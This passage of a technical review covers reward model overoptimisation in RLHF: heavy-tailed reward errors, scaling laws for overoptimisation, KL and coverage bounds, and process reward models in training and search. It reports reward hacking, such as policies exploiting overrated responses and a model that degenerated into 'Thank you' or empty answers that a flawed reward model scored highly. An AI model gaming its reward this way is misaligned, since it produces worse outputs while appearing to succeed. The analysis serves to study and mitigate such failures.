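The construction slightly raises the probability of very rare, very high-scoring responses. Suppose the error exceeds any large number t with probability 1/t³, so that it exceeds 1,000 once in a billion responses. A new policy writes such responses 0.5% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. Its average proxy reward rises by at least 5, and the KL divergence is only about 0.07 nats. If the policy instead writes responses with errors above 100,000, and does so 0.005% of the time, its average proxy reward rises by at least as much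 with a KL divergence of about 0.001 nats. The gold reward barely changes, since nearly all the responses are the same as before. With a normal error of standard deviation 1, raising the average error by 5 requires a KL divergence of at least 12.5 nats.

Kwa and colleagues think training is more likely to increase both the proxy reward and the divergence than to find these policies, so the gold reward could still improve. A bounded reward would rule out the problem, but clipping a reward can cause other errors when the true stakes are unbounded. They give the example of a stock-trading agent that would no longer try to avoid huge losses.

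Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a small model based on Pythia 1.4B. When Starling scored 16,000 responses written by Llama 7B-chat, the scores looked roughly normal. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to classify. They then ran an adversarial search for token sequences that Starling would score highly. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats but raise the average proxy reward by less than 0.03. This is evidence against heavy tails but not proof, because the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences.

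Heavy-tailed errors can make the gold reward rise and then drop back towards its starting level, but it can drop below that level only if the error depends on the gold reward. When the error is independent of the gold reward, best-of-n does at least as well on average as picking a response at random, because among responses with the same error, the better ones have higher proxy rewards and so are selected more often.

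Such dependence can make the gold reward fall even when the tails are light. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the gold reward is standard normal. Responses with a gold reward between −1 and 1 have a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4, and all others have no error. The error therefore averages zero at every level of gold reward. Keeping only responses with a proxy reward above 1 gives an average gold reward of about 0.74, but raising the cut-off to 3 lowers it to about 0.34. Excellent responses are rare, and errors never raise their proxy reward, so about 97% of the responses above the higher cut-off are mediocre ones that the reward model overrated.

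A real reward model could have this kind of error outside its training data. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit, and a policy that follows it will eventually write answers that are much too long. They had seen this happen in other experiments with the same set-up. These errors are systematic and related to quality, because they are largest for a kind of response that people dislike.

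### The founding experiment

Gao and colleagues measured how the gold reward changes as optimisation continues. Their gold model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation. The policy in most experiments was a language model with 1.2 billion parameters. They optimised it against each proxy with best-of-n and, separately, with PPO, leaving out the KL penalty in the main PPO runs.

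In both cases the gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, they fitted two laws for the gain in gold reward:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

PPO: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The PPO curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and then falls more slowly. Gao and colleagues warn that the PPO law probably fails near the initial policy, where its slope is infinite.

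*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* chose its best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and the law then successfully predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The test of the PPO law was weaker because, as the conference version explains, the paper chose that law's form after seeing all the data and tested only whether constants fitted to part of the data would extrapolate.

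Larger reward models delayed the fall. In the best-of-n law, both constants changed smoothly with the reward model's size. In the PPO law, a single α fit all sizes, and β shrank as the reward model grew. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons gave a large improvement, but training four times on the same comparisons gave none.

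In these experiments, the size of the policy made surprisingly little difference to how much it exploited the reward model. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold reward than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. But its gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was almost the same.

Gao and colleagues attribute the gap between α and the proxy reward's steeper slope to regressional Goodhart, the error that arises even with independent noise. They expect β to come mostly from responses outside the reward model's training data. This fits the mathematics, since independent normal noise cannot make the true reward fall, but they did not measure the two kinds of error separately.

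Results for individual prompts are less regular than the averages, as one of their prompts shows. The prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the highest-scoring answer was "A sponge", with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. With n = 100, the winner was a confused answer about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. With n = 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole, with a proxy reward of 0.95 and a gold reward of 0.55. The gold model scored the pothole answer above the correct one, so it makes errors too. Gao and colleagues note that any mismatch between the labels and what people want would cause further overoptimisation, which their design cannot detect.

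### PPO against best-of-n

PPO had a far higher KL divergence from the initial policy than best-of-n at the same reward. Best-of-n stays close to the initial policy, and its divergence grows roughly with ln n. PPO changes the policy again at every update, and its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates. Some of those changes may be unrelated to the reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much two different methods have optimised.

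The two methods looked much more alike in a plot of gold reward against proxy reward. PPO at first needed a higher proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward later peaked higher.

The appendix of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* lists a GAE bootstrapping parameter, λ, of 0.95 for PPO. Because λ was below 1, the critic's predictions went into PPO's estimates of which tokens had helped. Best-of-n has no critic, no bootstrapping and no policy training, yet it still overoptimised. A wrong reward model and a selection step are therefore enough to produce overoptimisation without a value head.

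The experiment cannot show whether the critic made PPO's result better or worse. The methods differ in many ways besides the critic, and Gao and colleagues did not report runs with other values of λ. Critic errors could have contributed to PPO's larger gap at the start, but so could the many small updates or the choice of learning rate. Gao and colleagues mostly used default PPO settings and say other settings might produce different trends.

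They also tested the KL penalty in separate PPO runs. It raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but did not improve the gold reward. The penalty worked like early stopping, limiting how far the policy moved without steering it towards better responses. They caution that this finding may be especially sensitive to the settings.

Replacing the fixed reward model during training might help more. If engineers collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model k times on the way to a distance d, the PPO law implies that the final gold reward is higher by βd ln k. This result assumes that α and β stay the same each time and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues did not test it. Because the calculation leaves α unchanged, new data would reduce the errors that cause the fall but not regressional errors.

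### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, they find that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

Their theory treats each possible response as a draw from a normal distribution of gold rewards with standard deviation σ, and a response is suitable for a given prompt with probability p. They prove that no policy can gain more than

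σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The limit from K follows from applying the same inequality as for the ceiling on the reward error to the gold reward. The limit from M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contains no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than find the best of those 2pM, and the expected maximum of 2pM normal draws grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

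Aouad and colleagues also prove that a policy can come within a constant factor of this limit. In their construction, the annotator compares every pair among about √(2M) responses, which is enough to rank them all. They suggest setting the budget K close to ln(pM), since a smaller budget wastes some of the data and a larger one risks overoptimisation. In practice p is unknown, so this is more a guide to how the budget should grow than an exact setting.

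The researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the gold model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, spread over up to 1,000 prompts. They then tested the proxies on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each, using best-of-n and a method that reweights the sampled responses by their proxy rewards. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold reward at any strength of optimisation. An engineer without access to the gold reward could not count on achieving this maximum, because it requires stopping at exactly the right point.

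With the smallest proxy, noiseless labels and best-of-n, a straight line in √(log M), where M is the amount of data, explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward. A line in √M explained 80.3%, and one in M explained 57.1%. The √(log M) line explained 98.9% of the variation for the middle proxy and 97.2% for the largest. This is strong evidence that growth in the peak gold reward slows sharply as data accumulates.

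The evidence for the square root is weaker. For the smallest proxy, log M explained 99.0%, and its difference from the square root was not statistically significant. When random noise reversed about a third of the labels, log M did slightly better than √(log M) for that proxy. The two are hard to tell apart because √(ln M) increases only from 2.5 to 3.6 over the whole range, and each fit uses just ten models. But the square root fit significantly better for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels.

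Aouad and colleagues conclude that optimising against a reward model closely resembles using noisy comparisons to choose among independent Gaussian variables. This is nearly the same as the best-of-16 example, but the noise now comes from limited data. The law also seems to hold despite some departure from the theory, because the gold rewards were not quite normal and were skewed towards low scores for all four prompts they examined. They did not train a policy with PPO, so the law has not yet been tested on a method that uses a critic.

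Their theory does not explain why the gold reward falls. Their proxy is the average gold reward given the comparison data, which is the kind of adjusted estimate that Smith and Winkler recommend. Its predictions are right on average even for the response chosen for its high proxy score, so optimising it harder does not lower the gold reward on average. Reward models trained in the usual way are not guaranteed to have this property.

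The theorem caps the gain in gold reward, while the ceiling derived earlier caps the reward error. The σ in the theorem is the spread of the gold rewards, and the σ in the earlier ceiling describes the error. A budget of 2 nats therefore limits the gold gain to twice the first σ and the reward error to twice the second. Once the budget exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), the cap on the gold gain stops rising because the data allows no further gain, but the ceiling on the error continues to rise with √K.

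## How much of the growth over timesteps carries over to a single score per response?

Q-learning can add an error at every step and then multiply the total when it turns its estimates into actions. That multiplication does not carry over to a single score per response. Length still has some effect, because longer responses give the optimiser more texts to choose from.

### The worst case

Suppose the proxy reward p(y) is never more than ε away from the gold reward g(y). Let ŷ be the response with the highest proxy reward and y* the one with the highest gold reward. Then

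g(ŷ) ≥ p(ŷ) − ε ≥ p(y*) − ε ≥ g(y*) − 2ε

The outer steps use the limit on the error, and the middle one holds because no response has a higher proxy reward than ŷ. The loss from the wrong score is therefore at most 2ε, regardless of the response's length. It reaches 2ε when the reward model underrates the best response by ε and overrates by ε a response that is 2ε worse. A KL penalty doesn't change the result, because the penalty is the same under both rewards.

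Suppose each step has its own reward, which is wrong by up to ε. The errors add up, so a policy's value can be wrong by up to ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1−γ). *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024) gives the same limit for a learner that predicts every transition correctly. By the argument above, the chosen policy then loses at most 2ε/(1−γ), or 200ε at γ = 0.99. This loss doesn't require bootstrapping, since a planner that calculated every value exactly from the wrong rewards could lose as much.

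Approximate value iteration is an idealised relative of Q-learning. In each round it recalculates every state's value from the previous round's estimates, taking the maximum over actions. If each round adds an error of up to ε, the resulting policy can lose up to

2γε/(1−γ)²

in the long run, which is 19,800ε at γ = 0.99. The proof in Munos (2007), *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration*, has two stages. Each round passes on γ times the previous error and adds up to ε, so the value estimates end up wrong by at most ε/(1−γ), or 100ε. Acting on those estimates then multiplies the error by 2γ/(1−γ).

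Singh and Yee had already proved a bound for the second stage in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions* (1994). If every value is within δ of the optimal one, an agent may prefer a next state that it overrates by δ to one that it underrates by δ. This mistake reduces its return by up to 2γδ, and the agent can repeat it at every later step, for a total loss of up to 2γδ/(1−γ). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis (1996) with an independent derivation.

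*On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer and Lesner, 2012) gives an example in which both factors occur together. The states form a row, and from each one except the first, the agent can either move down one place with no penalty or stay and take a penalty. The best policy always moves. At γ = 0.99, errors of ε per round can accumulate until the agent overrates a distant state by nearly 100ε and underrates the state below it by as much. After discounting, these errors favor staying by almost 198ε, so staying looks as good as moving even when the penalty is that large. An agent that stays takes the penalty at every step, for a discounted total approaching 19,800ε.

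| What is wrong by up to ε | Largest loss | At γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole response | 2ε | 2ε |
| The reward at every step | 2ε/(1−γ) | 200ε |
| Every round of value iteration | 2γε/(1−γ)² | 19,800ε |

The extra factor of 1/(1−γ) in the last row appears because the agent keeps using the policy from the latest round. If it works backwards through the policies from all the rounds instead, it incurs the penalty in the example only once, and Scherrer and Lesner's limit falls to 2γε/(1−γ). The factor also disappears if the values stop changing between rounds. Munos gives a limit of 2ε/(1−γ) for values that one more exact update would change by at most ε.

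For a response of H tokens without discounting, that limit becomes 2Hε, because the estimate at the start can be up to Hε below the best achievable value and up to Hε above what the policy collects. So even if engineers trained a language model with Q-learning over tokens, the worst-case loss would grow with H rather than H² once the values had converged.

The comparison uses the same ε for a whole response's score as for a single step's reward, which makes the single score look better. If the score were the sum of H step rewards, each wrong by ε, it could be wrong by Hε, and the largest loss would be 2Hε, the same as with per-step rewards. Scoring once prevents the error from multiplying over timesteps, but the error in that one score can still be large, and it may be larger for long responses.

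### A typical case

Errors rarely combine in the most harmful way, so a case with random errors is also useful. The following toy calculation is made up for illustration. Each of the H positions has m = 4 options, which makes 4^H possible responses. All are equally good, so any difference between their scores is noise. The noise is independent and follows a standard normal distribution.

Start with one draw of noise for each complete response, as with a fixed reward model. Picking the highest-scoring of N responses is the optimiser's curse again, so the earlier limit of σ√(2I) applies. Here σ is 1 and the mutual information I is ln N, which gives

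E[max] ≤ √(2 ln N) = √(2H ln m)

If every backup draws fresh noise, the Q-learning recursion applies instead. Each maximum adds 1.03, the expected value of the largest of four draws, so the excess without discounting is 1.03H.

| Positions | Possible responses | Excess with one draw per response | Excess with fresh noise at every backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 10 | about 1 million | about 4.9 | 10.3 |
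| 100 | about 10⁶⁰ | below 16.7 | 103 |
| 1,000 | about 10⁶⁰² | below 52.7 | 1,029 |

Length therefore still affects a single score, because there are more possible responses at greater lengths. But making a response 100 times as long multiplies the excess by only about 10.

Growth in proportion to H doesn't require bootstrapping either. If every token had its own reward with its own fixed noise, a policy that always chose the highest-scoring token would gain 1.03H from noise alone. Searching over whole responses could gain more. The total noise in a response has a standard deviation of √H, which limits the gain to √H × √(2H ln m), or about 1.67H.

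A KL budget limits the excess further. If all responses are equally likely at first, always writing the highest-scoring one requires a divergence of H ln 4, which is about 14 nats for 10 positions and 139 for 100. With a budget of K = 10 nats, the excess is at most σ√(2K), or about 4.5, at any length.

That cap holds only if the budget covers the whole response. The divergence of a response is the sum of the average divergences at its tokens. If training moves the policy by 0.01 nats per token, a 1,000-token response uses 10 nats and a 4,000-token response uses 40, which doubles the cap to 8.9. With a fixed budget per token, the cap therefore grows with the square root of the response's length.

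The table probably exaggerates the effect of length on a real reward model. Such a model tends to make similar errors on responses that differ by only a word or two, so there are far fewer independent errors than possible responses.

### Which causes of overestimation carry over

Selection on noise carries over directly, because an optimiser that favours high scores also favours overrated responses. This happens whether the optimiser takes an explicit maximum or shifts a policy's probabilities, as PPO does.

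Errors from extrapolating beyond the data carry over too. A Q-network estimates the values of actions missing from its data, and a reward model estimates the scores of kinds of text that nobody compared. In both cases, optimisation moves towards actions or text whose estimates are too high.

The use of the learner's own estimates as targets does not carry over. A reward model is trained on preferences from people or from another model, never on its own earlier scores. Optimising a policy against a fixed reward model changes which responses the policy produces but not how each response is scored, so the average proxy reward can never exceed the highest score the reward model gives to any response. In the edge-of-reach experiments, by contrast, Sims and colleagues saw Q-values pass 10¹⁰ with nearly accurate rewards.

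### One round of improvement or many

Experiments in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data, give some idea of how much harm comes from feeding an optimised policy's values back into training. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) compared three ways of using such data to control simulated robots.

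The one-step method estimates the Q-values of the policy that collected the data. It then trains a new policy to choose actions with high estimates while staying close to the recorded behaviour, and stops there. The multi-step method then estimates the new policy's Q-values from the same data, improves the policy again and repeats these two steps. The iterative method alternates between single small updates to the Q-values and to the policy, as most earlier algorithms did.

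"One step" here means one round of improvement, which can include thousands of gradient updates. During that round, the policy trains against a fixed scoring function, as it does in RLHF. One version of the method samples several actions and keeps the one with the highest estimate, much as best-of-n does with responses.

For the most direct comparison, Brandfonbrener and colleagues used the same KL penalty for all three methods and tried six strengths for each. The scores below are averages over ten training runs, and higher is better. "Medium" data came from a moderately skilled policy and "random" data from an untrained one.

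| Robot and data | One-step | Multi-step | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 55.6 | 40.8 | 47.4 |
| Walker2d, medium | 85.6 | 75.9 | 75.4 |
| Hopper, medium | 83.3 | 53.0 | 54.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium and expert | 93.5 | 93.6 | 93.6 |
| Walker2d, medium and expert | 110.9 | 76.3 | 108.2 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 102.1 | 101.3 | 82.7 |
| HalfCheetah, random | 6.9 | 13.7 | 16.3 |
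| Walker2d, random | 6.1 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Hopper, random | 7.8 | 15.4 | 9.7 |

One round was clearly best on the medium data and never far behind on the mixed data. Goo and Niekum (2021) independently found in *You Only Evaluate Once* that an algorithm with a single evaluation stage was competitive on part of the same benchmark.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues explain the result by treating errors in the values as a hidden reward. Suppose the evaluation makes an error e(s,a) at each state and action, and this error is the same for every policy. A policy's estimated value is then its true value plus the discounted sum of the errors along its path. The policy that collected the data seldom visits states and actions with large errors, so its estimated values are fairly accurate. Each further round of improvement can move the policy towards larger positive errors, and the next evaluation carries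 those errors back into the value estimates of earlier states.

To test this, they compared estimated values with the returns the policies earned on the medium HalfCheetah data, and found that the iterative method's estimates were too high. They then evaluated the same policies with new Q-functions trained from scratch on separate data. The new estimates did not have the same upward bias, but they still became less accurate as the policies moved away from the data. This is good evidence that the upward bias came from optimising repeatedly against the same data, while unfamiliar actions caused separate errors.

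However, the one-step method still bootstraps when it estimates the Q-values of the data-collecting policy. The next action in each target comes from that policy, so the target doesn't take a maximum over actions and seldom relies on guesses about unfamiliar ones. The experiment therefore tests the harm from repeatedly evaluating and improving a policy on old data, and is weaker evidence about the harm from bootstrapping itself.

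Repeated rounds can also help, because they pass correct information back along with the errors. This probably explains why they did better than one round on random data for two of the three robots, since random data covers many actions and comes from a poor policy. When Brandfonbrener and colleagues mixed random and medium HalfCheetah data, one round became the better choice with surprisingly little medium data.

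### When a reward model is badly wrong about a few responses

One can object that neither calculation describes real reward models well. The 2ε bound requires the error to be at most ε for every possible response, including nonsense that nobody would write. If the reward model overrates a single response by 20, ε is at least 20 and the guarantee may be worthless. The toy calculation assumes independent errors, but a reward model that favours long answers overrates many of them together, so its errors are correlated.

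Munos raised a similar problem with the bounds for value iteration, which use the largest error, while common training methods keep the average error low. Munos's alternative combines the average error with a coefficient for how much the states the agent will visit can differ from those in the training data. *Error Propagation for Approximate Policy and Value Iteration* (Farahmand, Szepesvári and Munos, 2010) refined this by averaging the differences instead of using the largest one.

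The theory of RLHF has taken the same approach, under the name of coverage. As before, let π₀ be the initial policy, π the optimised policy and e the reward error, and suppose the reward model's training responses came from π₀. Then

E_π[e] = E_π₀[(π/π₀)e] ≤ √(E_π₀[(π/π₀)²]) × √(E_π₀[e²])

The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. The last factor is the root-mean-square (RMS) error on the kind of responses used in training. The factor before it is the coverage coefficient, which is 1 if the policy hasn't changed and rises as the policy gives more probability to responses that were rare in the data. Tang, Chen and He (2026) prove this bound in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* and extend it to cases where the prompts also change.

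In the earlier example of a one-in-a-million trick that earns a reward error of 20, the RMS error is only 0.02. But a policy that always uses the trick has a coverage coefficient of 1,000, so the bound is 1,000 × 0.02 = 20, which equals the policy's average error.

Length can matter much more in this bound than in the toy calculation. Suppose training changes each token's distribution slightly and independently, so that the average squared probability ratio is 1.01 per token. Over 1,000 tokens these averages multiply to about 21,000, and the coverage coefficient is about 145. The KL divergence is only about 5 nats, so with normal errors the ceiling σ√(2K) would be about 3.2 times the RMS error. The bound is much weaker because it assumes nothing about the error except its average size.

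Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, show how some tasks avoid this exponential growth. They consider data that gives only the sum of the step rewards for each sequence of actions. Their bound depends on how much more often the new policy takes a given action in a given state, rather than how much more often it produces a given sequence. The state-by-state ratio can be exponentially smaller because many sequences pass through the same state. They conclude that learning from these totals needs no more data than learning from step rewards, apart from factors that grow polynomially with length.

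That advantage depends on different sequences sharing states. In a language model, the state is the entire text so far, so the last state and the last token make up the complete response. The two ratios are then equal, and the exponential advantage disappears unless many texts can share a simpler description.

Coverage also affects how much harm optimisation can do. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, explain that a method that only maximises the learned reward typically needs data covering every policy it might choose, because it can go wrong if even one uncovered policy has an inflated reward. A pessimistic method lowers its estimates where the data leaves them more uncertain, so it needs good coverage only of the policy it is meant to match.

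They argue that the usual KL penalty is too weak to provide this pessimism, and propose adding a penalty on χ² divergence. This divergence is the average squared probability ratio minus 1. In Kwa and colleagues' heavy-tailed example, the policy with a KL divergence of only about 0.07 nats has a χ² divergence of about 25,000, because it makes one-in-a-billion responses much more common.

*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) notes that one version of pessimism requires the learner to know the policy that produced the data and to have, in advance, a useful limit on how badly its reward model could fit the true reward. If that limit is too cautious, the guarantee becomes very loose.

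Nor can any algorithm remove the problem completely. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study methods that choose among a model's responses with an imperfect reward model. For a comparison policy whose average probability ratio to the initial policy is at most C, they prove that every such method has cases in which it falls short of that policy by at least

¼√C × (RMS reward error)

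provided C is at least 16. With C = 100, the shortfall can be 2.5 times the RMS error, however much computation the method uses. Best-of-n can do worse than this, and it eventually overoptimises as n grows. On a set of school mathematics problems, its accuracy first rose with n and then fell, while a pessimistic method based on χ² divergence levelled off.

Better data can help with reward errors that better optimisation cannot fix. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) consider an automated judge that agrees with experts on almost everything but overrates some rare bad responses. Checking ordinary samples seldom reveals these errors, so they propose asking experts to label samples from a distribution that favours responses optimisation could make common.

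In their simplified model, each label corrects the judge on only one kind of response. If 100 kinds of bad response together make up 0.1% of what the initial model writes, then by their formulas about 1,500 labels from the proposed distribution are enough to find all 100 with 95% probability. Even 70,000 labels on ordinary samples would probably leave enough errors for strong optimisation to exploit. In experiments with clinical notes and with sycophancy, correcting the judge on the targeted samples reduced reward hacking, but correcting it on ordinary samples did not.

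## When is training a language model more than a single-step problem?

The bounds for a single score treat the whole response as one choice. But a language model writes one token at a time, so one can also describe the same training as a long series of choices. Errors accumulate when a method uses learned scores or value estimates before the response is finished, or when one round of training starts from the results of the previous one, not because the training is described as a series.

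### One action or many

In a contextual bandit, the learner sees a situation, takes one action, receives a reward and stops. RLHF fits this description if the prompt is the situation and the whole response is the action. The reward is then the reward model's score minus the KL penalty for the whole response.

Alternatively, each token is an action, with the score paid at the end marker and a share of the KL penalty at every token.

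If the learner uses only the rewards it received, both descriptions lead to the same update on average. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so

∇ log π(y|x) = Σ ∇ log π(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1})

Multiplying the gradient of the response's log-probability by the total reward gives the bandit update, in which every token gets the same credit. When a token-level learner computes a token's credit, it can leave out the penalties on earlier tokens, since the token cannot change them. This reduces the noise in the update without changing its average.

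Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, argue for treating the whole response as a single action. The reward model scores only finished responses, so in their view estimating a value for every partial response adds complexity and bias for little benefit. Researchers usually accept that bias to reduce noise. Ahmadian and colleagues expect noise to be less of a problem for a pretrained model than for a learner that starts from scratch, because a pretrained model puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step. In their experiments, the single-action approach performed as well as modelling partial responses, and training was faster.

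The bandit description also loses nothing, because adding a token to a text always produces the same longer text. But a learner that bootstraps can still overestimate values when transitions are deterministic, as DQN did in deterministic Atari games.

The case for treating each token as an action starts with the KL penalty. With π₀ as the initial policy, the policy that best trades the score against the penalty chooses each token with probability proportional to

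π₀(y_t | x, y_1 … y_{t−1}) × V(x, y_1 … y_t)

where V is the average of exp(score/β) over the ways π₀ might finish the text. The best choice of token therefore depends on a value for each partial response, even though the reward model scores only complete ones.

Knowing these values can greatly reduce computation. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) considers a model that writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, when the goal is a text with no c. A 100-letter text sampled as a whole meets the goal about once in 4 × 10¹⁷ attempts. A sampler with the correct values can reject each c as it appears, so it needs to draw only about 150 letters.

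Giving different parts of a response different credit is also more useful when responses are long. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts DeepSeek-R1's average response at about 23,000 tokens on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition. GRPO gives all those tokens the same credit, so one wrong step near the end makes thousands of sound tokens less likely.

### A learned reward for every step

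A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a solution as well as, or instead of, the final answer. Each step's reward can be wrong, and a learner that sums the rewards also sums their errors.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) replaced the sum of step rewards with their minimum, so a solution is worth only as much as its worst step. Every step up to and including the worst one receives that minimum as its return, and later steps receive zero.

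Scoring a solution by its lowest step score, rather than by the sum, keeps errors from adding up across steps. If each of n step scores is wrong by at most ε, the sum can be wrong by as much as nε, but the minimum can be wrong by at most ε. For 20 steps and ε = 0.1, the sum can be off by 2 and the minimum by 0.1. By the same argument as for a single score, choosing the solution with the highest estimated minimum loses at most 2ε in true minimum score, regardless of the number of steps.

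Cheng and colleagues tested both versions on about 8,000 mathematics problems with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba. With summed rewards, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model's average score on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 to around 30. With the minimum, the best checkpoint scored 49.3, slightly above the 48.3 from training on checked final answers alone. Models trained with a PRM also reached the same accuracy as final-answer training in about 30% as many steps.

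The summed version collapsed because the process reward model (PRM) gave high scores to steps that discussed how to approach a problem. The model learned to write more of these steps and stopped solving the problems. The main experiments used RLOO, which has no critic, so bootstrapping did not cause the collapse. But using the minimum step reward instead of the sum also changes which steps get credit, so the comparison doesn't show how much adding up errors contributed.

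Taking the minimum does not correct the PRM's errors either. At about step 270, the PRM's rewards rose sharply while the number of correct answers fell. The model had started writing irrelevant responses such as "Thank you" or nothing at all. Because the PRM reads from left to right, it had no way to detect that no solution would follow, and it scored these responses as harmless first steps. This is an ordinary reward error that can occur even in a single-step problem. Adding checked answers for a tenth of the problems kept training stable and raised the average score to 53.3.

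### Selecting at every step

A PRM can also guide a search without training the policy. In beam search, the model writes several possible next steps, the PRM scores them, and the search continues from the best few. Best-of-n selects only once, after every solution is finished.

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared the two against the same PRM on 500 school competition problems, using a version of Google's PaLM 2. The PRM was really a value function, trained on sampled continuations to predict the chance of reaching the correct answer.

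Beam search was clearly better with a small budget, but it often fell behind best-of-n as the budget grew towards 256 solutions. On the easier problems, its accuracy dropped as the budget rose, but best-of-n's did not. Beam search stayed ahead on moderately hard problems, and neither method helped much on the hardest. Snell and colleagues suggest that the PRM's judgements on easy problems are already mostly right, so a stronger search mainly amplifies the misleading features the PRM has learned to reward. On harder problems the model rarely samples a correct answer, so guidance at each step can help. Some of the selected solutions ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others were only one or two steps long.

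The paper also tested looking ahead up to three steps before scoring each candidate, which should make the scores more accurate. With the same compute budget, this generally did worst, partly because the extra steps used up the budget.

Later work found a similar pattern. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that guided search outperformed repeated sampling on two sets of mathematics problems when there were few samples, but fell behind as the number of samples grew. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) found that tree search guided by a process reward model (PRM) had no advantage over best-of-n, despite using more computation. The PRM's scores were most reliable at the end of a solution, and the tree search method with the best average rank used only those final scores.

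Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, explain how the failures add up. They call a partial solution viable if some continuation reaches the correct answer. A search that keeps one candidate at each step fails for good as soon as it keeps one that isn't viable. If the chance of this is at least δ at each of T steps, the search survives with probability at most

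(1−δ)^T

With δ = 2% and 40 steps, that is 45%. With δ = 5%, it is 13%.

The errors compound here because the search cannot recover a candidate it has discarded, not because one score is trained on another. Sampling more candidates makes it more likely that one is viable, but also more likely that a bad one receives an inflated score. Keeping w candidates reduces the problem but does not remove it, since the search still loses every viable candidate if w bad ones outscore them all.

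Joo and Klabjan's remedy is to keep high-scoring candidates that differ from one another, because similar texts tend to share scoring errors. This improved search guided by a process reward model by 17–35% on average without changing the reward model.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, examine a single selection. Suppose one candidate is correct and n−1 are wrong, the correct one is better by Δ, and every score has independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. The best score among the wrong candidates is then inflated by about σ√(2 ln(n−1)). This equals Δ when

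n = 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

which is about 8 candidates if Δ is twice the noise and about 91 if it is three times the noise. Dalal and colleagues expect larger pools to make the search worse.

The experiment used three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions. A search of width k chose among k² candidates at each step. The candidates' scores came from either a trained PRM or the model's own perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

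| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | PRM, width 1 | PRM, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

The quality of the scorer clearly matters. The two declines are less certain, with standard errors of up to 3.4 points, and the theory does not fully explain them. If the noise is independent, choosing the highest score still finds the correct candidate more often than choosing at random from the same pool. A real decline would therefore mean that perplexity systematically ranks certain kinds of wrong answer too high.

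Selecting at every step can help. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that beam search has an advantage over best-of-n when token probabilities, estimated from sampled continuations, guide the steps and a reward model scores only complete responses. The risk comes from discarding partial responses based on unreliable scores.

### Value functions for tokens

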